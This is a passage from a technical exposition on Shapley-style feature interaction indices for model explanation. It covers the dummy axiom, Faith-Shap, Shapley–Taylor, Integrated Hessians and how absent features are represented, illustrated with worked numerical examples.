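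Joint Shapley values give the same pair 8/9 because they also divide v(N) among all the sets that get a score, so each set counts only when it arrives as a group. The generalised Shapley value's scores don't have to add up to v(N). Its scores for the three pairs alone are 9, 5 and 6, which add up to twice v(N).

Marichal and colleagues' own dummy axiom requires a group S to score v(S) if it adds that same amount to every set of features outside it. Such a group is called a dummy coalition, a looser notion because its members can interact with outside features as long as those interactions cancel. This is not a problem when the score measures the group's total contribution. In the game [1, 3 present] − [2, 3 present], the group {1, 2} scores zero, which is right because adding both features together never changes the game's value.

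Subtracting the members' individual Shapley values from a group's generalised Shapley value can give zero even when the features interact. Derks and Tijs proposed this difference as a profitability index, to show whether players gain by merging. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2025), in *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games*, point out that it compares two different games, one in which the group acts as a single player and one in which everyone acts separately. In the three-feature example, the pair {1, 2} has a generalised Shapley value of 9, and its members have Shapley values of 4 and 5, so the difference is zero. Features 1 and 2 do interact, but the 4 that they produce together is already split equally between their individual Shapley values, so the subtraction removes it.

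### The added-value index

The added-value index is closer to an interaction measure. It compares what a set achieves with what its members achieve on average in other sets. Harris and colleagues take the index from a 2019 article by AlShebli and colleagues, and it has the same formula as the "synergy value" of Rahwan and colleagues.

Rahwan and colleagues illustrate this with schoolchildren who do assignments in groups. An anxious pupil may do well alone and badly in every group. If we compared a group's mark with the marks its members get working alone, we would blame each group for a loss that comes from the pupil. Rahwan and colleagues therefore use the pupil's average performance as the benchmark and count only departures from it as synergy.

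To get a feature's benchmark, list every set that contains it, compute its Shapley value in the game restricted to each of those sets, and take the average. In the three-feature example, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 2 in the games on {1} and {1, 3}, and 4 in the games on {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. Its average is 3. Feature 2 has an average of 4, and feature 3 an average of 1. The score for {1, 3} is

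v(13) − 3 − 1 = 3 − 4 = −1

The set {1} also scores 2 − 3 = −1, so adding feature 3 changes nothing. The whole −1 comes from feature 1 doing worse than usual without feature 2. It would be a mistake to read it as an interaction between "good" and "matinee".

Rahwan and colleagues impose two conditions on features of this kind. The first is that adding a null player to a set leaves its synergy unchanged. In their example, players 1 and 2 are worth 10 and 20 separately and a million together, and player 3 is null. They find it reasonable to say that the synergy between 1 and 2 is still there when player 3 joins. The dummy axiom instead requires the synergy of {1, 2, 3} to be zero. Both answers make sense. The set {1, 2, 3} has synergy under their condition because it contains {1, 2}, but none under the dummy axiom because player 3 is not needed for that synergy.

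Their second condition, which they call "dummy-synergy", applies to every game. If we subtract every set's synergy from its value, what remains must be an additive game, one in which every player is a dummy. The condition does not require zero synergy for a set that contains a dummy. In the three-feature example, the index satisfies it while giving {1, 3} a score of −1.

### Coopetition indices

Aleandri and Dall'Aglio want to know whether the members of a group tend to cooperate or compete. Their first setting is voting, where a coalition either wins or loses. For each way of splitting a group S into two blocks S₁ and S₂, they calculate

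v(S₁∪S₂∪T) − v(S₁∪T) − v(S₂∪T) + v(T)

This is the discrete derivative of a pair, with blocks in place of single players. It is averaged over the possible splits and then over the backgrounds T.

Aleandri and Dall'Aglio don't use the ordinary interaction index on groups of three or more because its sign doesn't reliably distinguish cooperation from competition. Suppose three voters decide an issue. If a proposal needs all three votes, their Shapley interaction index is 1. If any one vote is enough, the index is also 1, although the voters are now rivals who could each win alone. If any two are enough, it is −2. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio's own index gives 1, −1 and 0 in these cases, which matches the ordinary meaning of cooperation and competition. Their objection is to how the sign of a higher-order derivative is read, so it also applies to sets without dummies.

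Null players do dilute the new index. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio ask for this explicitly, on the grounds that such a player weakens both the group's power to cooperate and its power to compete. For pairs, the index is a weighted average of ordinary discrete derivatives, so a pair with a null player scores zero. For larger groups, it only shrinks. In the three-feature example, the set {1, 2, 3} has three splits:

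- {1} against {2, 3}: 10 − 2 − 4 + 0 = 4
- {2} against {1, 3}: 10 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 4
- {3} against {1, 2}: 10 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 0

The average is 8/3, compared with 4 for {1, 2}. So the index satisfies the dummy axiom for pairs and breaks it for triples.

In a later paper, Aleandri and Dall'Aglio make this shrinking an axiom and use it with three others to uniquely determine each of two versions of the index. Adding a null player to a pair reduces the score to two thirds of its value in both versions. Adding one to a group of five reduces it only to 30/31 of its value in the first version and 14/15 in the second. The reduction therefore gives readers little indication that a large set contains an irrelevant feature. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio also extend the index only to monotone games, in which adding a player never lowers the value. Many models produce games that are not monotone, including the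 sentiment model in which "not" lowers the score.

### The solidarity value

Economics has a well-known argument for giving something to a player who contributes nothing. Nowak and Radzik (1994) keep the efficiency, additivity and symmetry of the Shapley value but drop its rule for null players in *A Solidarity Value for n-Person Transferable Utility Games*. In their value, members who contribute more than average to a coalition support their weaker partners.

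Nowak and Radzik's solidarity value uses the same weights as the Shapley value, but replaces each player's marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all its members. In the three-feature example, the coalition {1, 2, 3} loses 6 without feature 1, 7 without feature 2, and 1 without feature 3, so each feature gets credit for the average, 14/3. Over all coalitions, features 1, 2 and 3 get about 3.6, 4.0 and 2.5. Their Shapley values are 4, 5 and 1.

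The solidarity value breaks part (i) of the axiom, and part (ii) does not apply to it because it scores only single players. Its justification does not seem to carry over to explaining a model. People who produce something together can decide to share it, and giving a partner more than the partner produced does not misstate who produced what. But in an explanation, if "matinee" always adds 1 to the output, a score of 2.5 gives the reader a false idea of the effect of removing it.

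The reason could apply if the scores determined payments, for example to people who supplied data for a model. They might agree to share some of the money with weaker contributors. But they would be choosing a rule for dividing money, and they would still need an accurate account of what each contribution did to the model.

### Total importance or joint effect

Most of the disagreement is about whether a set's score should measure how much the set matters in total or its members' joint effect beyond their separate effects. The three-feature example shows how each measure responds when we add the dummy, feature 3, to {1} or {1, 2}.

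| Measure | {1} | {1, 3} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Generalised Shapley value | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Joint Shapley value, order 2 | 22/9 | 8/9 | 2 | no score |
| Added-value index | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coopetition index (Shapley–Owen version) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8/3 |

The generalised Shapley value rises by exactly 1 each time, which is what feature 3 contributes. Kępczyński and Skibski require this of measures of total worth: adding a dummy i to a group must raise the group's score by v(i). They call this axiom "Dummy Player" and rename Grabisch and Roubens's version "Dummifying Player". No measure can satisfy both, because if feature 1 scores 4 by itself, {1, 3} must score 5 under "Dummy Player" and 0 under "Dummifying Player".

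Kępczyński and Skibski prove that this choice separates two families of measures. They start from linearity, symmetry and two weaker conditions. The first is that a group's score is never negative when no synergy is negative, and the second is that removing a null player does not change the scores of groups without that player. If they add the rule for total worth, the score of every group S is a weighted sum of the synergies m(T) of all sets T that share at least one member with S. If they add Grabisch and Roubens's rule instead, the sum includes only sets T that contain all of S.

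Both families can use the same weights, and one such choice gives the generalised Shapley value in the first family and the Shapley interaction index in the second. For {1, 3}, the sets that overlap the pair and have a non-zero synergy are {1}, {3} and {1, 2}. The generalised Shapley value counts the first two in full and half of the third, so it is 2 + 1 + 4/2 = 5. The interaction index is zero because no set with a non-zero synergy contains both 1 and 3.

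The other three measures fall outside both families. Joint Shapley values measure contribution, but adding feature 3 to {1} lowers the score from 22/9 to 8/9, whereas a measure of total worth should rise by 1. This makes it hard to compare sets of different sizes, although Harris and colleagues can fairly say that each score is a share of the output. The added-value and coopetition indices describe the synergy or cohesion found somewhere within a group. That might suit someone choosing a team, but it is less useful for learning which features the model combines, because a high score for a triple may come entirely from two of its members.

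The case for the dummy axiom is strong when a method labels its output "interaction". Readers will take a nonzero score for {"good", "matinee"} to mean that the two words affect each other, which they don't in this model. The axiom would be a mistake for a method that reports the importance of a set, because it would give {1, 3} a score of zero even though removing both features from the full input lowers the output by 7. Harris and colleagues call interaction indices complementary to their measure.

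An analyst can also report both quantities. Kępczyński and Skibski propose two measures for this, the Union Shapley value and the Intersection Shapley value. Both divide each synergy by the number of features in its set. The union value adds up these shares for all sets that overlap the group, and the intersection value for all sets that contain it. For any two features, the union and intersection values add up to the sum of the features' Shapley values. In the three-feature example, {1, 2} has a union value of 2 + 3 + 4/2 = 7 and an intersection value of 4/2 = 2, which add up to 9. The pair {1, 3} has a union value of 5 and an intersection value of 0, so the pair matters even though its members do not interact.

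## Checking a formula against the axiom

Running a method on a few games that contain a dummy can expose a violation of the axiom, but it can't prove that there are none. For a linear index, the formula itself gives the answer. The index satisfies part (ii) exactly when its score for every set S of two or more features has the form

I(S) = the sum of p(T) × (discrete derivative of S at T) over all backgrounds T

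The weights p(T) can be any numbers, including negative ones, as long as they do not depend on the game. They can differ from one set S to another.

### Why every weighted sum of derivatives passes

For a pair {i, j}, the derivative at T is what i adds when j is present minus what i adds when j is absent. If i is a dummy, it adds v(i) in both cases, so the derivative is zero at every background T, and so is any weighted sum of the derivatives. The same argument works for larger sets.

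This half of the proof does not need linearity. An index defined as the largest absolute derivative of each set also satisfies part (ii), although it isn't a weighted sum. So a non-linear formula that doesn't have the form above may still pass, but it needs its own proof.

### Why no other linear index passes

The score that a linear index gives to {1, 2} is a weighted sum of the values of v. With three features and v(∅) = 0, it is

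I(12) = α₁v(1) + α₂v(2) + α₃v(3) + α₁₂v(12) + α₁₃v(13) + α₂₃v(23) + α₁₂₃v(123)

Grabisch and Roubens find the coefficients by applying the axiom to unanimity games. The unanimity game of a set K has the value 1 when all of K is present and 0 otherwise. Every feature outside K is null in this game, so the axiom requires I(12) = 0 if K lacks feature 1 or feature 2. The formula gives I(12) as the sum of the coefficients of all sets that contain K, so this sum must be zero.

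Three of these games make feature 1 null:

- K = {2, 3}: α₂₃ + α₁₂₃ = 0
- K = {2}: α₂ + α₁₂ + α₂₃ + α₁₂₃ = 0, so α₂ + α₁₂ = 0
- K = {3}: α₃ + α₁₃ + α₂₃ + α₁₂₃ = 0, so α₃ + α₁₃ = 0

In the last two lines, α₂₃ and α₁₂₃ cancel because of the first line. What remains is that adding feature 1 to a set reverses the sign of the set's coefficient. The games in which feature 2 is null give the same result for feature 2:

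- K = {1, 3}: α₁₃ + α₁₂₃ = 0
- K = {1}: α₁ + α₁₂ = 0
- K = {3}: α₃ + α₂₃ = 0

Now write q for α₁₂ and p for α₁₂₃. The equations give α₁ = α₂ = −q, α₁₃ = α₂₃ = −p and α₃ = p. Substituting these into the formula gives

I(12) = q[v(12) − v(1) − v(2)] + p[v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3)]

The brackets are the derivatives of {1, 2} without and with feature 3, so q and p are the weights.

With more features, we start from the set that contains everything except i and remove one feature at a time. Each equation adds one new pair of coefficients, because the earlier equations have already cancelled the others. For a set S of any size, the coefficient changes sign whenever a member of S is added. The 2^s coefficients that share a background therefore have the same magnitude and alternate in sign, as in a discrete derivative.

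By the same argument, the score of a single feature i is a weighted sum of its marginal contributions. If i is a dummy, this sum is v(i) times the total of the weights, so part (i) imposes the additional condition that the weights add up to 1. Fujimoto and colleagues restate the theorem as an equivalence for all non-empty sets but omit this condition. Taken literally, their version would allow an index that doubles every Shapley value.

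### Two ways to read a formula

Published formulas often don't mention discrete derivatives. If a formula is written in terms of v, we can check the coefficients directly. For each member i of S and every set K without i, the coefficients of v(K) and v(K∪i) must add up to zero.

Marichal and Roubens give a formula of this kind for their chaining interaction index. The coefficient of v(K) in the score of S has the size

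s / [n × (n−1 choose r−1)]

where r is the number of features in S∪K. Its sign is positive if an even number of members of S are missing from K, and negative if the number is odd. When a member of S joins K, the union S∪K stays the same and the sign changes. The two coefficients therefore cancel, and the index passes.

A formula in terms of synergies is even easier to check. A linear index satisfies part (ii) exactly when its score for S uses only synergies of sets that contain all of S. In the unanimity game of K, the only non-zero synergy is m(K) = 1. If some member of S is outside K, that member is null and S must score zero, so m(K) cannot appear in the formula for S. Conversely, suppose the formula uses only synergies of sets that contain S. If S contains a dummy and at least one other feature, then so does each of those sets, so their synergies are all zero and S scores zero. The generalised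 Shapley value fails this check because its score for {1, 3} includes m(1).

We can also write the synergy m(S∪T) as an alternating sum of the derivatives of S at the subsets of T, as Dhamdhere and colleagues prove.

### What symmetry adds

Without symmetry, the score of a pair among 20 features can have a different weight for each of 262,144 backgrounds. Symmetry reduces these to 19 weights, because each weight then depends only on the number of features in the background, and it makes the weights the same for every pair. In general, under symmetry, the weights depend only on n and the sizes of S and T.

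Grabisch and Roubens prove this with a game that isolates a single weight. For the pair {1, 2} and the background {3}, the game has value 1 when feature 3 and at least one other feature are present, and 0 otherwise. At {3}, the derivative of {1, 2} is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. At every other background, the four values are either all 0 or all 1, so the derivative is zero. The score of {1, 2} is therefore minus the weight of {3}. Swapping the names of features 3 and 4 leaves the score unchanged by symmetry, so {3} and {4} must have equal weights.

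Fujimoto and colleagues need two conditions besides symmetry to turn the weighted sum into an average. Their dummy partnership axiom makes the weights add up to 1. Their k-monotonicity axiom requires non-negative scores whenever all derivatives of sets with 2 to k members are non-negative, which makes the weights non-negative for larger sets. A set's score then always lies between its smallest and largest derivatives.

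### The indices that pass

A simple random procedure produces most of the known indices. We choose a number x between 0 and 1, let each feature outside S join the background with probability x, and compute the derivative of S. The average result is a weighted sum of derivatives, so it satisfies part (ii) however we choose x. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that every symmetric index in their class, where the weights are probabilities, comes from some rule for choosing x.

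- **Shapley interaction index:** all values of x are equally likely.
- **Banzhaf interaction index:** x is always 1/2, so every background has the same weight. For single features, this gives the Banzhaf value, the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions.
- **Chaining interaction index:** x has the density s·x^(s−1), which favours large backgrounds for sets of two or more.
- **Synergy:** x is always 0, so only the empty background counts.
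- **External interaction index:** x is always 1, so only the background with all the other features counts.
- **Shapley–Taylor index:** for sets as large as the order of explanation, x has the density s(1−x)^(s−1), which favours small backgrounds.
- **Faith-Shap index:** for sets as large as the order of explanation, the density of x is proportional to x^(s−1)(1−x)^(s−1), which favours backgrounds of medium size.

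The middle column below gives the weight of a single background with t features. The last column gives the total weight of all backgrounds of that size, for a pair of features out of five. The rows for Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap apply to sets whose size s equals the order of explanation.

| Index | Weight of one background | Pair among five features: total weight of sizes 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
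| Shapley interaction | t!(n−s−t)! / (n−s+1)! | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 / 2^(n−s) | 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 |
| Chaining interaction | s(s+t−1)!(n−s−t)! / n! | 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 |
| Synergy | 1 if t = 0, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| External interaction | 1 if t = n−s, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | s·t!(n−t−1)! / n! | 4/10, 3/10, 2/10, 1/10 |
| Faith-Shap | [(2s−1)! / ((s−1)!)²] × (s+t−1)!(n−t−1)! / (n+s−1)! | 1/5, 3/10, 3/10, 1/5 |

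The chaining and Shapley–Taylor weights are mirror images. Suppose the features arrive in a random order. The Shapley–Taylor index uses the features that arrive before both members of a pair as the background. The chaining index uses all the other features that arrive before the later member, so its backgrounds are usually larger. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single player and uses the features that arrive before it.

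The Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices have separate formulas for sets smaller than the order of explanation. Shapley–Taylor gives such a set its synergy, so at order 2 a single feature i scores m(i) = v(i), as part (i) of the axiom requires for a dummy.

Faith-Shap also starts from the synergy, but it then corrects for synergies that are too large to have a score of their own. At order 2, the score of a single feature i is

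m(i) − the sum of [2(u−2) / (u(u+1))] × m(T)

over all sets T that contain i and have u ≥ 3 members. If i is a dummy, every synergy in the sum is zero and the score is again v(i).

### Why passing does not select an index

The weights matter a great deal, even among indices that all satisfy the axiom. *Faith-Shap* uses the example of eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. With fewer than two people, the output is 0. Otherwise, each person present adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.1, because its members may not get along.

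The derivative of a pair is 1.9 when nobody else is present, because the two can now do the task. It is −1.1 when one other person is present and −0.1 when two or more are. The indices average these three numbers differently:

| Index | Score of each pair |
|---|---|
| Synergy | 1.9 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0.1 |
| Shapley interaction | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −0.091 |
| Chaining interaction | −0.1 |
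| External interaction | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −0.114 |

*Faith-Shap* argues that the score should be close to −0.1, the penalty for each pair. That describes a pair in a large team well, but 1.9 is right for two people who have to work together without anyone else. The dummy axiom can't determine which score is right, because no player in the game is a dummy.

Efficiency rules out some of these indices but still leaves many. In the unanimity game of three features, symmetry gives each feature the same score a at order 1, and efficiency requires 3a = 1. At order 2, symmetry gives each feature a score a and each pair a score b, and efficiency requires only 3a + 3b = 1, so a can be any number as long as b = 1/3 − a. The dummy axiom doesn't determine a either, because none of the three features is a dummy. If the game has further features, they are dummies, and the axiom only gives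 zero to every set that contains one of them.

Shapley–Taylor uses a = 0 and b = 1/3, while Faith-Shap uses a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. In the model with the bonus c, Faith-Shap therefore gives each pair c/2 instead of Shapley–Taylor's c/3, and each feature 1 − c/6 instead of 1. Both sets of scores add up to 3 + c. Any weighted average of the two indices also satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

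A formula can also satisfy the axiom and still have the wrong scale. In one place, Marichal and Roubens print the weight of m(T) in the Shapley interaction index as 1/(|T|+s−1), where |T| is the size of T. The correct weight, which appears later in the same paper, is 1/(|T|−s+1). The misprinted formula satisfies part (ii) because it uses only synergies of sets that contain S, and it satisfies part (i) because the two weights are equal when s = 1. But in the three-feature example, it gives {1, 2} a score of 4/3 instead of 4. A quick way to catch such errors is to compute the score of {1, 2} in the game [1, 2 present], where every index in the table of weights gives 1.

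### What the extra conditions add

Researchers have added several conditions to arrive at a single index.

- **Recursive condition:** the interaction of a set equals the interaction of its other members when feature j is always present, minus their interaction when j is always absent.
- **Interaction distribution:** in the unanimity game of T, a proper subset of T scores zero if it is smaller than the order of explanation.
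- **Faithfulness:** for every set of features, the scores of its subsets must add up to approximately the value of the set, with the smallest possible weighted squared error.

The recursive condition determines all interactions once we know the scores of single features. It gives the Shapley interaction index if those scores are Shapley values, and the Banzhaf interaction index if they are Banzhaf values. Grabisch and Roubens also state the condition in terms of a merged player. In that form, the interaction of {1, 2} is the value of the merged pair, minus the value of feature 1 in the game without feature 2, minus the value of feature 2 in the game without feature 1. In the three-feature example, this is 9 − 2 − 3 = 4.

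Fujimoto and colleagues consider the recursive condition too technical and replace it with one about partnerships. The interaction among a partnership's members must equal the value of the single player formed by merging them. For the chaining index, they instead require a partnership's score to be a multiple of each member's score, where the multiple depends only on the partnership's size. This condition, together with Shapley's form of efficiency, in which the scores of single features add up to v(N), selects the chaining index from their class.

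Interaction distribution leads to the Shapley–Taylor index. It keeps large synergies out of the scores of small sets and assigns them all to sets of the highest order. *Faith-Shap* objects that this can hide how teams of intermediate size perform. If each pair in the team of eleven reduces output by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the full team produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. A single person also produces 0, so each person's individual score is zero. By efficiency and symmetry, every pair scores zero too, even though a team of five produces 3.

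Dhamdhere and colleagues raise a similar objection to the Shapley interaction index. In a majority vote among three features, a pair's derivative is 1 without the third feature and −1 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages the two to zero, although no feature can win alone. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3, and the chaining index gives −1/3. Faith-Shap satisfies efficiency but also gives each pair zero, so efficiency does not prevent this result.

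Faithfulness alone does not guarantee the dummy axiom. For example, suppose a game on three features equals 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, so feature 3 is null, and we fit it with a constant and a score for each feature. If all eight subsets count equally, the best fit gives feature 3 a score of zero. If the full set counts twice and the others once, the best fit gives features 1 and 2 a score of 13/24 each and feature 3 a score of 1/24. Feature 3 gets a positive score because, under this weighting, features 1 and 2 are more often both present when feature 3 is present.

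*Faith-Shap* proves that an index of this kind satisfies the dummy axiom if the weighting treats the features as independent, each with its own probability of being present. If all weights are finite and the index must also be symmetric, only two parameters remain free. Equal weights for all subsets give the Faith-Banzhaf index, whose highest-order scores match those of the Banzhaf interaction index. Efficiency requires an exact fit for the empty and full sets. Only one weighting meets this requirement along with the dummy axiom and symmetry, and it gives the Faith-Shap index.

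### Integrated Hessians

The test for weighted sums applies to indices computed from a game. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which is computed from a neural network's derivatives instead. Integrated Hessians extends Integrated Gradients, which scores a single feature by multiplying its change from baseline by the model's average slope in that feature along the straight line from baseline to input.

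The Integrated Gradients score of feature j is itself a function of the input. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients to this function to find how much of j's score is due to feature i. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the results for both orders of the pair and write the score of {i, j} as

2(x_i − x_i′)(x_j − x_j′) × the average of st × D(st)

where s and t range independently from 0 to 1, and D(st) is the mixed second derivative of the model in x_i and x_j at the point x′ + st(x − x′).

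If x_i is an additive feature, differentiating the model with respect to x_i gives a function of only x_i, and differentiating again with respect to x_j gives zero. D is therefore zero along the whole line, and so is the score of {i, j}.

The mixed second derivative, D, is the continuous counterpart of the discrete derivative. With the other features at their baseline, integrating D over the rectangle between the baseline and input values of x_i and x_j gives the discrete derivative of the pair at the empty background. Integrated Hessians uses only the points on a line and multiplies D by 2st, which averages 1/2, so its score differs from the discrete derivative even for a simple product.

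We can write the three-feature example as the model

F = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + 4x₁x₂

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 for each feature. The mixed second derivative in x₁ and x₂ is 4 everywhere, and the average of st is 1/4, so the score of {1, 2} is 2 × 4 × 1/4 = 2. Each order of the pair contributes 1. The other half of the joint effect goes to the single features, which score 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4. The mixed derivatives that involve x₃ are zero, so {1, 3} and {2, 3} score zero and feature 3 scores 1. The total is 3 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 10.

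Recursive Shapley does the same with the Shapley value. At order 2, if a synergy's set has u features, each pair in the set gets 2/u² of the synergy and each single feature in it gets 1/u². The formula for a pair uses only sets that contain the pair, so the method satisfies part (ii). In the three-feature example, it gives the same scores as Integrated Hessians.

Janizek and colleagues designed their method for neural networks of any architecture, but the formula needs second derivatives. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and these have a sharp corner. A small model of this kind is

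F = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), each feature alone produces 0 and the two together produce 1, so the pair's discrete derivative is 1. But the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where it does not exist, so a program that evaluates it at points off the line will report zero interaction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that a smooth function can approximate such a unit as closely as we like. As the smoothed corner gets sharper, the pair's score approaches (ln 2)/2, about 0.35.

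For smooth models, we can check a method on products of powers such as x₁x₂². Lundstrom and Razaviyayn study analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series around the baseline. They prove that if a linear method's scores for the Taylor approximations converge to its score for the model, then its scores for products of powers determine the method. Such a method satisfies Null Feature if, for each product, it gives zero to every set that contains a feature missing from the product. Integrated Hessians satisfies the axiom because it gives {i, j} a share of 2m_i·m_j / m², where m_i and m_j are the powers of the two features and m is the sum of all the powers. The share is zero if either feature is missing, because a missing feature has power zero.

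### Synergy functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also extend synergies to continuous inputs. They fix a baseline and compute the synergy of S in the baseline game for each input x. This gives a function of x, which they call the synergy function of S.

Their example is the model

F = a + bx₁² + c·sin x₂ + dx₁x₂²

with a baseline of (0, 0). If both features are at the baseline, the output is a. Varying only x₁ adds bx₁², so this is the synergy function of {1}. Varying only x₂ adds c·sin x₂, the synergy function of {2}. What remains, dx₁x₂², belongs to {1, 2}.

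The synergy function of S depends only on the features in S, and it is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. If it is not zero everywhere, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call it a pure interaction of S. They prove that every model can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus pure interactions of different sets.

They then ask which method for scoring all sets of features satisfies four conditions:

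- **Completeness:** the scores of all non-empty sets add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- **Null Feature:** a set that contains a null feature scores zero.
- **Baseline test:** S scores zero if the model is constant whenever all features outside S are at their baselines.
- **Linearity for zero scores:** if S scores zero in a model G, adding G to another model does not change the score of S.

The only such method gives each set the value of its synergy function at x. Suppose the function is a pure interaction of S. Null Feature gives zero to every set with a member outside S, because the function does not depend on that member. The baseline test gives zero to every smaller set inside S, because the function is zero when any member of S is at its baseline. Completeness therefore gives the whole value to S. For a general model, we can add the pure interactions of the other sets one at a time. Each gives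 S a score of zero, so linearity for zero scores keeps the score of S the same.

Without Null Feature, the other three conditions don't determine a unique method. With two features, for example, we could give {1} half of its synergy function and add the other half to the score of {1, 2}, and all three conditions would still hold. But for the model F = x₁ with a baseline of zero, {1, 2} would then score x₁/2, although the model ignores x₂. Null Feature prevents the effect of a single feature from appearing in the score of a larger set.

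The baseline test rules out methods that give part of a joint effect to smaller sets. Integrated Hessians satisfies Null Feature but fails the baseline test because it gives each single feature a quarter of x₁x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version that assigns the synergies of single features and pairs directly to those sets and uses Integrated Hessians only for the rest.

### Scores for the three-feature example

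Only Recursive Shapley and Integrated Hessians give {1, 2} a score other than 4, because they assign half of the joint effect to the single features. The Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and Recursive Shapley scores are for order 2, and the scores for both versions of Integrated Hessians are for the model 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + 4x₁x₂.

| Method | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
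| Shapley interaction | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chaining interaction | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| External interaction | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recursive Shapley | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
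| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

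## Choosing how absent features are represented

An index can pass every check on its formula and still assign interactions to a feature that the model never uses. The dummy axiom restricts how scores are computed from a game, but not how the analyst turns the model into a game by deciding what replaces an absent feature. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* separates three choices behind an explanation: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to summarise the results as scores, which is the only choice the axiom restricts.

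Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, pointed out this gap for the Shapley value. They use "dummy" for features of the model itself, with the meaning Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give to "null". To avoid confusion with null and dummy features in a game, we call a feature "ignored" if changing it alone never changes the model's output.

### One model, three games

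Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins, scored 0 or 1, and X₃ is a copy of X₁. Real data sets contain such copies, for instance when they record the same length in centimetres and in inches. The model is x₁·x₂, so its output does not depend on x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1.

There are three common ways to fill in the absent features:

- In the baseline game, they take their values from one fixed reference input, here (0, 0, 0).
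- In the marginal game, they take their values from a random row of the data, whatever the present features are, and v(S) is the average output.
- In the conditional game, v(S) is the average output over only those rows that match the input on every feature in S.

Many papers call the marginal game "interventional" and the conditional game "observational", and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) gives these as alternative names. The values of the three games are:

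| Features present | ∅ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal game | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conditional game | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The difference is clearest for the set {2, 3}. In the baseline game, x₁ is 0, so the value is 0. In the marginal game, x₁ is 1 in half of the draws, so the value is 1/2. The other half combine x₁ = 0 with x₃ = 1, which never happens in the data. The conditional game uses only rows with X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 1, and X₁ is 1 in all of them, so the value is 1.

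Feature 3 is null in the first two games. In the conditional game, it adds 1/4 to the empty set, 1/2 to {2}, and nothing to {1} or {1, 2}, so it is not even a dummy. The discrete derivatives in the conditional game are:

- {1, 2}: 1/4 without feature 3 and 0 with it
- {2, 3}: 1/4 without feature 1 and 0 with it
- {1, 3}: −1/4 without feature 2 and −1/2 with it

The Shapley interaction index averages the two derivatives of each pair. Together with the Shapley values of the single features, this gives:

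| Game | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/8 | −3/8 | 1/8 |

The largest interaction in the conditional game is between features 1 and 3, which the model does not combine. Changing the index would not make this interaction zero, because any average of −1/4 and −1/2 is negative. No index violates the axiom here, because feature 3 is not a dummy in the conditional game, so its interactions need not be zero.

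The conditional scores do make sense as a description of information. Feature 3 predicts the output as well as feature 1 does, so the two share the interaction with feature 2. The −3/8 reflects that once we know one copy, the other adds nothing. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes these two cases for correlated inputs as synergistic and redundant interactions.

### Which games keep an ignored feature null

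When a feature that the model ignores joins a set in the baseline game, one coordinate of the input changes from its reference value to its actual value. The output stays the same, so the feature is null. The marginal game is the average of the baseline games that use each row of the data as the reference input, so a feature that is null in all of them is also null in the marginal game.

The same argument works for an additive feature, which enters the model only through its own term g(x_i). In a baseline game with reference value r_i, the feature always adds g(x_i) − g(r_i). Averaging these constants over the reference values gives another constant, so the feature is a dummy in the marginal game too.

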